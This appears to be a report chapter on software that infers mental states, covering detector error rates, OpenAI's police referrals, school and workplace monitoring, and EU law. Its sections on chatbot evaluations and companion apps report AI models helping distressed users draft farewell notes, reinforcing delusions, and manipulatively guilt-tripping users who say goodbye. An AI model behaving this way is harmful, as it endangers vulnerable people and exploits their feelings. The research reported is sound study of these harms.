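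OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, because small differences in how a rare event is measured can greatly affect the result. If nobody using ChatGPT had psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's software correctly cleared 99.93% of users, it would still wrongly flag 0.07%, the same share as the published estimate. OpenAI didn't publish the software's error rates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 0.07% is mistaken. The true figure could also be higher, since the estimate leaves out people who are ill but show no sign of it in their chats.

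### A detector that is right 99% of the time

A detector's sensitivity is the share of affected people it flags, and its specificity is the share of unaffected people it does not flag. Suppose that OpenAI's figure of 0.07% is correct, so that 700 of every million users are affected and 999,300 are not. The table shows the results for two detectors, both with a sensitivity of 99%.

| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
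|---|---|---|
| Affected users it flags | 693 | 693 |
| Affected users it misses | 7 | 7 |
| Other users it wrongly flags | 9,993 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 6.5% | 41% |

More than nine in ten of the first detector's flags are wrong, even though it sounds excellent. The second produces a tenth as many false positives, but more than half of its flags are still wrong. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations, much as a highly accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

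Among 1.2 billion users, the first detector would produce almost 13 million flags a week. If each flag took five minutes to review, the company would need about 27,000 full-time reviewers. The second detector would require about 4,200. To hire fewer people, a company can make the software flag only the most blatant conversations, but the software will then miss far more than seven of the 700.

Human review works as a second test. If reviewers recognised 90% of the affected people the first detector flags and dismissed 95% of the false alarms, they would confirm 624 affected people and about 500 others, so 56% of the confirmed cases would be correct. However, the whole process would miss 76 affected people instead of seven. This calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the software's. In practice, a convincing piece of fiction might mislead both, and then review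 would help less.

The ratio of false alarms to real cases is much worse for violence, because very few people are about to attack anyone. If one user in a million were planning an attack, even the second detector would flag about 1,000 innocent people for each attacker.

### What happens after the flag

A detector that is wrong nine times out of ten may still be good enough, depending on what the company does with its flags. Let p be the probability that a flag is right, B the benefit of acting if it is right, and C the harm of acting if it is wrong. Acting does more good than harm on average if

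p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

If showing a crisis line to someone who needs it does 100 times as much good as showing it to someone else does harm, it is worth showing whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1%. The first detector's 6.5% is high enough for that. If sending police to the right person does only five times as much good as sending them to the wrong person does harm, p has to be above 1/6, or about 17%, and only the second detector meets that threshold.

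These ratios are invented, and the real ones cannot be calculated, because they depend on how one weighs a life that might be saved against the fear and humiliation of a larger number of people. B is also not always positive, because a suicidal person may be worse off after a visit from armed officers than after a talk with a friend, even if the software was right about him.

Mild responses can also do harm. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that a chatbot that withdraws from the conversation when someone mentions suicide may leave that person feeling dismissed and discourage them from seeking help again. Experts often disagree about what a good response looks like. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

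### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, according to Canadian police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before dying by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had known about the suspect's ChatGPT account before the shooting and had not told the police.

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canadian ministers. OpenAI's automated system detected the account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but didn't report it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold for reporting at the time. After police released the suspect's name, OpenAI discovered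 that the same person had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

OpenAI had changed its criteria by the time of the letter. It had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement several months earlier, and now accepted that a user might pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the account under the new criteria. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued the company in September.

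In this case, the software correctly flagged the person eight months before the attack. The decision that followed was the failure, though it isn't clear that the reviewers misread the messages. They were looking for signs of an imminent attack, and the user may not yet have formed the intention they were trying to detect.

Whether the old threshold was a mistake depends on how many other accounts looked similar, which OpenAI hasn't published. If the company had closed 5,000 such accounts in a year and one of their owners had gone on to kill, any rule that reported that owner would also have reported the other 4,999. If there were only 20 such accounts, reporting all of them would be easy to defend.

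Banning a user without reporting them may be the worst available response. The company can no longer see what the user writes, unless it notices that they have opened a new account, and nobody else learns that there is reason to worry.

### Should companies report more people?

The strongest argument for a lower threshold is that potential victims can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about. Huxiu describes a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida who told ChatGPT in detail how he planned to kill his former girlfriend, and that she didn't know about the threats. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, reviewers read them and the company told the FBI, which passed them to the local sheriff. Detectives compared the chats with text messages he had sent her and arrested him about six days later. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation, with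 an ankle monitor for the first two.

This case also shows that a report is useful when the user names a particular victim and police can check the chats against evidence from outside ChatGPT. The man named a woman who had ended their relationship by phone because she feared his reaction. He had kept contacting her from temporary numbers after she blocked him.

A case in Brazil is harder to judge. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC article, describes a 36-year-old farmer who wrote to ChatGPT for almost two months about killing his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. Police arrested him in June, one day before what they believed was his deadline for the killing. They say what they found at his home confirmed the report. His lawyer says he was talking nonsense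 to a chatbot and committed no crime. The farmer spent 54 days in custody, and prosecutors had not charged him when the article appeared in September.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that the lawyer also complains that OpenAI handed over only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, because a man who makes a violent remark unprompted has revealed something different from one who is answering a chatbot's questions or continuing a story it helped to write. Experts interviewed by Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, raised a similar concern about judging such chats without their full context.

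Rijo reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, only about one for every six million weekly users. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories as support, one about the Brazilian farmer. It didn't say how many referrals led to charges, how many the police dismissed, or whether the total was rising. Other companies also report users to the police. A Florida woman faces a felony charge after Anthropic told police what she had written to its chatbot Claude (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*).

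Better statistics would help, but they couldn't fully settle how accurate the referrals are. If police arrest someone before he acts, nobody finds out whether he would have acted, so a prevented murder can look the same as a false alarm. Failures to report dangerous people are easier to count, because a company could check whether people it banned but didn't report later turned violent. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, and the number who did would be among the most useful figures it could include.

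One objection to a lower threshold is that it produces more false positives, since each step down brings in people who are less likely to be dangerous. A wrong report to the police wastes an officer's time and can also endanger the person reported. In The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the United States, about one in five of the people killed had shown signs of mental illness. False reports may also fall more often on groups whose language the software or the reviewers misread.

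The people most in need of help may also keep quiet. Psychotherapists have faced this problem since 1976, when California's Supreme Court ruled in the Tarasoff case that they must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient threatens. Many other states adopted similar duties. The economist Griffin Edwards compared states with and without them, and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. One explanation is that some dangerous patients stopped confiding in therapists, or that therapists avoided treating them. A comparison between states can't rule out other causes, and the result may not apply to chatbots. Still, the finding is a strong reason not to assume that more reporting saves lives.

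The two sides disagree partly because they have different users in mind. For threats against an identifiable person, OpenAI's newer criteria are easier to defend than the old ones, because someone planning an attack has no reason to tell a chatbot the target, means and timing. When users threaten only themselves, a crisis line or trusted contact can help at much less risk than the police, whose involvement is hard to justify unless the user's life is in immediate danger. In both cases, the company can lower its threshold for a careful human investigation without lowering its threshold for a police report.

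### What chatbots still miss

Most people at risk will never be investigated, so the chatbot's own response matters a great deal. In August 2026 Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published the largest independent test described so far in this report. As Axios reported in *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of AI models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 kinds of behaviour. To make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns from them, but not the chats themselves.

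Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or to reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing farewell notes, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. They often suggested seeking support and provided the requested material in the same answer. This is an improvement, since older models more often provided the material alone, but a hotline number does little good if the rest of the answer helps someone prepare for suicide.

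Mental states are harder to detect when someone asks for help with a task, because the request looks ordinary. If a woman who wants to die asks only for a warmer last paragraph in a letter to her sister, the model has a clue to her intent but no direct statement of it. The woman with the sick-leave note revealed the pressure she felt at work just as indirectly.

All of Transluce's simulated users were in crisis, so the results show how often models miss distress but not how often they wrongly detect it. A model that treated every sad poem as an emergency could still do well on this test. The test also measured only the chatbots' answers, not the separate software that companies use to flag accounts for review.

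OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports even faster progress, with the share of acceptable answers in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and delusions rising from 27% in August 2025 to 93% that October. However, the company built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older version was bound to score low. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used 589 real conversation histories from 18 people, and found that newer and larger models didn't consistently behave better. Longer histories also led to substantially more harmful responses, and people in serious trouble may well have the longest histories.

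### Monitoring pupils

American schools were using software to look for suicidal and violent intent years before chatbot companies began reporting users. Products such as Gaggle and GoGuardian Beacon scan what pupils write on school accounts or devices, including homework, searches and chats with friends. Depending on the product and the school, an alert may go to the company's reviewers, a counsellor or the police.

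In December 2024 The New York Times described two software alerts that brought police to families' homes at night. In Neosho, Missouri, a 16-year-old had told a friend that she planned to take an overdose. The software alerted the school's head counsellor, who called the police, and an officer woke the girl's mother. The girl had already taken the pills, but she reached hospital in time. In Connecticut, officers had a 17-year-old's parents wake her so that they could question her about something she had typed, a poem she had written years earlier. The police left within minutes, but the visit shook her badly.

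An alert about violence can have harsher consequences. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that when classmates teased a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee about her tan and called her Mexican, she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle, the software her school used, flagged the joke. Police arrested her the same morning, and she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended and should have treated the remark as a chance to teach her.

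The Associated Press also obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 were false alarms caused by homework. About one alert in three was worth someone's attention, far better than the 6.5% calculated above. This is partly because Gaggle's staff screen alerts before schools see them, and because the alerts cover many problems besides suicide. Distress is also more common among the young. According to a figure cited by Platformer, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. If 2% of a school's pupils were at risk at a given time, and a detector had 99% sensitivity and specificity, 67% of its flags would be correct.

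The Lawrence records can't show how many pupils in danger the software missed. School staff and health professionals told researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, for a 2023 study about pupils whom nobody had known to be at risk until an alert. But the researchers found little evidence on how accurate the software is or whether it reduces suicides overall. In Polk County, Florida, almost 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospital examinations, according to the Associated Press. That count doesn't settle either question, because it doesn't show whether an examination saved a life or frightened a child who needed only a conversation.

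Schools have an advantage over chatbot companies because a counsellor who knows the pupil can ask her what she meant, but this works best during the school day. At midnight the counsellor may have only a line of text and a choice between phoning the parents and sending a police officer. In Connecticut someone phoned first, but the parents couldn't get to the phone in time, and the police arrived fifteen minutes later. A longer wait might have spared that family the visit, but a delay could have been dangerous for the girl in Missouri, who had already taken the pills.

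## Effects on the well-being of people whose states are inferred

The girl in Connecticut was upset because police officers came to her house. She might never have known about the alert on her poem if nobody had acted on it. Other people suffer just from knowing that software is inferring their mental states, or from learning what it has inferred.

Feeling watched, being told what a system has inferred, and being treated differently because of the inference can each harm a person without the others. A worker may feel watched by a camera that someone has switched off. If an app tells her that she seems anxious, she may start to feel anxious, even if it picked the word at random. Her manager may also take her off a project because of a mood score she never hears about. Most real cases combine these effects, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the harm.

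### Mood monitoring at work in 2026

Most of the evidence on how people are affected by having their mental states inferred comes from workplaces, where people often know about the monitoring and can't easily avoid it. Tech Brew, a business news site, reported in 2026 that products such as MorphCast, which estimates people's emotions during meetings, were already on sale. AI can also look for emotion and intent in workplace chat, according to Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026). In that article, Benjamin Granger of Qualtrics, which sells employee surveys, says that listening to employees becomes monitoring when it is done in secret.

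Some products that sound similar don't infer emotions. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports that Burger King is introducing Patty, an assistant in workers' headsets that tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you". Cashiers can say these words even when they are miserable, so the tracking doesn't measure how they feel.

Large technology companies have also applied for patents. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) lists filings by Microsoft on body language and facial expressions in meetings, by Amazon on emotions in the voice and by Nvidia on emotions in audio, besides the Meta wearable described earlier. The filings attracted attention after the Financial Times wrote about them in August, according to Smith's *Emotion Recognition at Work Is Now Illegal in the EU* (2026).

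Boyd and Andalibi (2023), in *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, analysed 86 patent applications and found that many of the proposed systems would take or prompt actions affecting people's jobs. They also warn that the systems' failures can go unnoticed. A manager who reads that an employee is "disengaged" usually has nothing to check that against.

### Knowing that software is reading you

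For *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers in 2021, for about 90 minutes each. Six knew that their employer used software to infer their emotions, and most of those six worked with the public. The other nine imagined that the monitoring they already had, such as security cameras, could also detect feelings.

One customer service worker said that the software prompted her to smile more if she didn't sound perky enough on a call, and that the monitoring drained her. Sociologists call it emotional labour when people produce or suppress feelings because their job requires it. For one teacher, emotional labour was also a way to protect her privacy. She said she controlled her face and voice during online lessons partly so that her employer wouldn't discover that she disagreed with an automated lesson plan.

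One of 15 people interviewed, a call-centre worker whose employer analysed webcam recordings, described constant worry. He and his colleagues had signed a consent form because they thought they would otherwise lose their jobs. A teacher's employer warned staff that they might not be rehired if they didn't show the right emotions. Some of the stress in these interviews may therefore come from fear of what an employer will do with the results. It is hard to tell from interviews how much is due to that fear and how much to discomfort at having one's mental state inferred, and the sample is too small to show how common either is.

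*Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) analysed written answers from 395 American adults. Of these, 289 came from a sample that matched the population by age, sex and race. The researchers added another 106 who were people of colour, transgender or non-binary, or had experience of mental illness, so that their views would not be lost. Participants first rated 28 descriptions of employers inferring emotions from speech or video for purposes that sounded helpful, such as diagnosing mental illness early, and then described any benefits and risks in their own words.

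Although the descriptions suggested benefits and mentioned no risks, 32% of participants saw no benefit to themselves. The most common worry was loss of privacy, reported by 50.9%, and 33.4% feared unfair decisions, such as being fired or refused a promotion. Only 5% mentioned a wrong conclusion about their health, so better accuracy would not resolve most of these worries. One participant wrote that knowing about the analysis would itself harm their mental health.

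These percentages come from an open-ended question, so more people might have agreed with each concern if asked about it directly. The participants were also only imagining a workplace with such software, and people who live with it might get used to it or find it worse than they expected.

### What studies of ordinary monitoring add

Research on electronic monitoring in general is much larger. It covers employers who record calls, track computer use or count output, and it says little about inferring emotions. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 samples. They found the following correlations with monitoring:

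| Outcome | r | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small. Suppose a company monitors half of its staff and stress follows a bell curve. A correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54% of the monitored workers are more stressed than the company's median worker, compared with 46% of the unmonitored workers. Still, companies usually introduce monitoring to improve performance, and it didn't do that.

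The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in field studies and zero in laboratory studies. Laboratory experiments may miss the effect because little is at stake. In one, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. But the field studies could just as easily overstate the effect, because almost all of them compared people who were already monitored with people who weren't, and employers may monitor stressful jobs, such as call-centre work, more closely.

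Feedback made a bigger difference. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress when the system gave workers feedback, and −0.02 when it didn't. This suggests that the results people receive, and their consequences, may matter more than the recording itself. The evidence is tentative because the comparison is between different studies, which also differed in other ways.

Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored them more openly and less invasively. The version published in *Personnel Psychology* in 2022, which covers 94 samples and 23,461 people, also found no evidence that monitoring improves performance and found that it raised stress whatever form it took. Openness may therefore make workers less resentful without reducing their stress.

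Emotion recognition could well be more stressful than a keystroke counter, because it is easier for a worker to type faster than to feel cheerful, but neither meta-analysis tested this.

### Machines that detect thoughts

*Mind-Reading Machines* (Grundke, Stein and Appel, 2021), accepted by the journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*, reports experiments comparing reactions to two kinds of inference. American volunteers read about Ellix, a fictional robot with more than 100 sensors. In one version, Ellix could detect what people think, such as what they want to do or whether they know the answer to a question. In another, it could detect what they feel. The first experiment, with 335 people, included a third version that mentioned the sensors but no ability to read minds.

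Participants rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt on a scale from 1 to 7. The thought detector averaged 4.01, the emotion detector 3.37 and the plain robot 3.50. In a second experiment with 536 people, the thought detector averaged 4.08 and the emotion detector 3.38. The two detectors differed by 0.35 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.37 in the second. With differences of that size, a randomly chosen person who read about the thought detector would be more uneasy than a randomly chosen person who read about the emotion detector about 60% of the time.

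Grundke and colleagues suggest that people are used to others noticing their emotions and have learned to control what they show, but have no practice at hiding thoughts. If so, software that infers intentions, such as a plan to resign, may disturb people more than software that infers moods.

An emotion-detecting robot seemed no eerier than an ordinary one, even though many of Corvite and colleagues' participants objected to emotion recognition. This may be because the text about Ellix didn't mention an employer or any consequences. People may mind a machine detecting their feelings less than their boss finding out about them. The robot experiments recorded reactions to a paragraph of text, so they can't show how anyone would feel after a month with such a robot.

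### Being given a label

People readily accept descriptions of themselves. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality description, telling each of them it was their individual result from a test. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. In 2017 Aaron Springer, Victoria Hollis and Steve Whittaker reported that users found reasons to trust software that supposedly rated the emotion in their writing, even though its ratings were random.

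A label can also change what people feel. Bodily signals are often ambiguous. A racing heart may mean fear or excitement, and a label suggests which. In a 2018 study by Hollis and colleagues, participants received feedback from a skin sensor. The researchers described the feedback either in positive terms or as a measure of stress, and participants' judgements of their own feelings shifted towards the description they were given. Jean Costa and colleagues used the same principle to help people in a 2016 experiment with 67 participants. A wristband that gave false feedback of a slow heart rate kept wearers less anxious than the comparison groups.

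Labels can change how people see themselves even when no one states them. Christopher Summers, Robert Smith and Rebecca Walker Reczek showed in 2016 that people treat a targeted advertisement as a judgement about themselves. Participants who believed their own browsing had led to an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product came to see themselves as greener, and were more willing to support an environmental charity. This happened only if the label was plausibly connected to their past behaviour.

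A chatbot could label its users in the same indirect way. If it has stored "anxious" in its user model and answers every question about travel with reassurance, the user may conclude that she is an anxious person. She might then avoid travelling, and her next messages would seem to confirm the label. None of these experiments tested a sequence like this. They were short and mostly concerned passing feelings or harmless traits. The effects of the most serious labels are the hardest to study, because researchers can't ethically tell randomly chosen people that they have depression.

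A correct label may help the person it describes. One participant in Corvite and colleagues' study hoped that a system might notice a relapse of their obsessive-compulsive disorder before they did, so that they could act sooner. Whether a label does harm probably depends on how the system words it. Someone told "You've written about sleeping badly four times this week" can think about what that fact means, but someone told "you are depressed" may accept the conclusion because a computer reached it.

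### Being treated according to an inference

A health care aide told Roemmich and colleagues about a coworker whose employer monitored staff emotions. When the employer raised concerns that her mood around patients was negative, the coworker felt forced to reveal that she was pregnant. The employer told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left. The story is second-hand, but if it is accurate, the software may have been right about her mood. Another employer could have used the same information to offer her lighter duties.

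About 31% of participants in Corvite and colleagues' study thought that emotion recognition could bring them more support or understanding if employers used it with care.

Detecting a problem earlier helps only if it leads to useful action. A 2005 Cochrane review of trials found that screening questionnaires for depression, used alone, had little or no effect on how doctors recognised and managed depression. Doctors have treatments to offer and a duty to their patients, so a mood score shown to a manager seems even less likely to help by itself.

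### Chatbots that respond to distress

The most encouraging trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that detects distress and responds to it. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College, who had trained the chatbot to provide therapy, reported the results in 2025. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use it for four weeks or to wait. Among people with depression, scores on a symptom questionnaire fell by about 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list.

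The difference is substantial, but people on a waiting list get neither attention nor hope of improvement, so part of it may have little to do with what Therabot said. Staff also supervised the conversations for safety. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that results from purpose-built systems don't extend to general chatbots, which nobody designed or clinically tested as therapy.

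Trials of general chatbots have been less encouraging. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks in 2025, randomly varying whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about. Conversations on personal topics left people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversations did, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. At the end of the trial, the people who had used ChatGPT most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. And because everyone had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

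Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute ran larger trials, also reported in 2025, with more than 3,000 people. They tuned a model to be relationship-seeking to varying degrees. A month of emotional conversations did not discernibly improve people's psychological or social health, even though relationship-seeking models made them more attached.

None of these three trials isolates the effect of mental-state inference. Therabot's users could tell it how they felt. To measure what inference adds, researchers would need to compare two versions of the same chatbot, one that responds to unstated feelings and one that responds only to what the user says outright.

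Vecchione and colleagues' study shows how dependence can develop. They interviewed 18 Americans who already used general chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, eight of whom then kept a diary for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal subjects without noticing. They valued having someone to talk to who was always available and didn't judge them, and some couldn't afford therapy. They also described becoming dependent and chatbots confirming only their side of an argument. Some set limits or stopped, while others continued despite their worries.

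This was a small group of existing users, so it can't show how many people become dependent. But it suggests why a companion that responds to every mood might be a problem even if it reads each mood correctly. A friend who is tired or disagrees gives someone a reason to calm down alone or reconsider. Vecchione and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that constant reassurance could reinforce the avoidance and reassurance-seeking associated with anxiety and OCD.

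A company that profits from long conversations has a reason to use what its system detects about users' mental states to keep them talking. In 2025 De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps and found that the apps responded manipulatively to more than a third, for example by making the user feel guilty for leaving. In their experiments such replies kept people talking out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Recognising a goodbye is easy, but an app that could tell when a user was about to lose interest could act before the user said goodbye.

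### Help with reading other people

Emotion recognition can also help people who find other people's feelings hard to read. In a randomised trial of 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12, published in 2019, Catalin Voss and colleagues at Stanford gave some of the children smart glasses that recognised facial expressions and named the emotion. These children used the glasses at home with their families for six weeks, alongside their usual therapy. They improved more on a parent-reported measure of social skills than the children who had only the therapy, but three other measures showed no significant difference.

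The glasses probably taught children which facial expressions people conventionally use to show emotions, rather than what their relatives felt. Learning those conventions may still be useful. The relatives also knew the software was analysing their faces and wanted the children to benefit, which makes this use much easier to defend than a report to a manager on employees' moods.

Some uses don't need to identify any individual's mood. For example, a meeting room could brighten its lights when a group seems bored without reporting who was bored. In *Towards Smart Workplaces*, Wu, Cmentowski and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people in eight university workgroups about offices that respond to a group's mood, for instance by changing the lighting. Participants expected such technology to preserve their privacy and autonomy.

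### People who don't know

People who don't know the software is in use can't feel watched by it or believe its labels, but they can still lose a promotion because of those labels. Interviews and surveys about emotion recognition mostly miss such people. In a study by Roemmich and colleagues, nine of the 15 participants weren't aware of any emotion recognition at work, though some may have been subject to it.

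If managers act on the scores, secrecy leaves workers unable to explain a bad week or correct a mistake. Workers may also find out eventually, and Ravid and colleagues' findings on openness suggest that they would resent secret monitoring more than monitoring they had known about. An employer could argue that secrecy is kinder because it spares staff the stress. This is partly convincing if nobody ever acts on the scores, but then there is little reason to collect them.

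Researchers could study these effects from company records, without asking workers how they feel about the software. A company could give mood scores to randomly chosen managers, then compare pay, promotions, sick leave and resignations among their staff with those among other managers' staff. Staff would need to consent to the experiment, so they would know that software might be inferring their moods, but not whether their own manager could see the scores.

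Long-term effects are just as uncertain. The Therabot trial followed people for eight weeks, Fang and colleagues' trial for four weeks, and Vecchione and colleagues' study for six months. A teenager who starts confiding in a chatbot at 13 could use one for five years before she leaves school, and a month-long trial can't show how that would affect her ability to recognise her own feelings or tell a friend about them.

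## What the law forbids, permits and misses

Most privacy laws rely on people to protect themselves. A company publishes a notice describing the data it collects, and people consent, refuse or opt out. But a worker can't object to a mood score she never learns about. *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, by the law professor Daniel Solove (2026), gives two reasons why AI inferences undermine these laws.

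A privacy notice covers the data a company collects, not what the company later infers from them. More than a decade ago, for example, the American retailer Target worked out which customers were probably pregnant from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins. The customers knew that Target could see what they bought, but not that it could learn about their health from this.

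Many laws protect sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, more strictly than other data. If a model can infer pregnancy from lotion purchases, treating those purchases as ordinary data leaves the pregnancy unprotected. But treating everything that might reveal a health condition as sensitive would bring nearly all data under the strict rules, and Solove sees no easy solution.

His argument works best against laws that rely on consent. He describes the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as requiring people to opt in, but consent is only one of its six legal grounds for processing personal data. Whichever ground a company chooses, it has to treat people fairly, stick to its stated purposes and keep its data accurate. Someone can invoke these duties against an inference she never agreed to, but only if she finds out about it.

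### A right to reasonable inferences

In 2019 Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford proposed regulating the inference itself. They argued that European law gave people weaker rights over conclusions drawn about them than over data they had provided. In 2014, for example, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that applicants for residence permits had a right to see the personal data in their files but not the official's legal analysis.

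The proposed "right to reasonable inferences" would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and those that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person concerned could challenge the inference afterwards.

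The employer in the opening section uses software that flags workers as disengaged because they log off early. It would have to justify using log-off times as evidence, explain why a guess about a worker's engagement should affect her promotion, and report how often the flags are right, which in that example means disclosing that 60% are wrong. This goes further than requiring a longer privacy notice, because the employer would have to justify the inference whatever the worker had agreed to.

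Companies may object that such explanations would reveal trade secrets, as Wachter and Mittelstadt recognised. They could largely avoid this by showing the details only to a regulator. It is harder to settle what counts as "acceptable". Statisticians can measure reliability, but people disagree about whether an employer may consider a worker's mood at all, and a general right would leave judges to decide this case by case.

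The GDPR already requires fairness and accuracy, but a worker usually has to discover an unfair inference before she can complain about it. The proposed right would add protection by making the company justify the inference in advance. The EU has not adopted the right in this form.

### Inferred data under the GDPR

The Court of Justice has since strengthened protection for inferences about sensitive matters. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which the head of a publicly funded organisation had to declare his private interests. The state ethics commission would then publish the declaration online, including his spouse's or partner's name. Readers could deduce his sexual orientation from that name, and the Court ruled that this was enough to trigger the GDPR's strict rules on sensitive data, even though a name isn't sensitive in itself.

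Later rulings went further. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that the strict rules can apply even if the information revealed is wrong and the company wasn't looking for it. In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if the medicines are only probably for the customer.

A company that infers depression from people's posts therefore can't defend itself by saying that it collected only posts. It needs explicit consent or another of the GDPR's exceptions. But the GDPR's list of sensitive data doesn't include sadness, loneliness, extraversion or a plan to resign. A mental state gets the strict protection only if it reveals something on the list, such as a health condition, a political opinion or a religious belief. The rulings also make Solove's dilemma worse, because it is hard to say which data can't be sensitive if a partner's name can.

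In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR. A leaked draft would have limited the strict rules to data that directly reveal sensitive facts. This would have undone much of the 2022 ruling, but the Commission dropped the change from the published version. The proposal was still pending in June 2026, when digital rights groups published a joint paper, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026). The groups object to new exceptions that would let AI developers keep sensitive data in their datasets if removing the data is impossible or disproportionately difficult.

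### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble cites the weak position of workers and students, the risk of discrimination, and doubts about the science as reasons for the ban.

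The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers only certified medical devices. An employer may not monitor general stress levels or look for burnout or depression, even to help employees. The safety exception applies to protecting life and health, but not to protecting property from theft or fraud. An employer could therefore measure the anxiety of someone operating dangerous machinery, but could not use the data to judge her performance. Software that detects a driver's fatigue is outside the ban because the Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states.

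The Commission defines the workplace broadly enough to include job applicants and volunteers, but the ban protects people only in certain roles. A school may not require a student to use a language-learning app that infers her emotions, though she may choose to use one herself. A supermarket may not use cameras to track its cashiers' happiness, but this ban doesn't stop it from using cameras to judge whether a customer is about to commit a robbery, as long as it has sufficient safeguards and doesn't track employees.

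Two other bans apply outside work and school. The Act forbids AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also forbids AI that distorts behaviour in this way by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. The dessert advertisement timed to a low mood would probably be legal because it does little harm. A ruinous loan offered to the woman with $40 left for the month might well be illegal, since her vulnerability is economic. Grief and loneliness aren't on the list, so a wealthy widower targeted in his grief would have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques.

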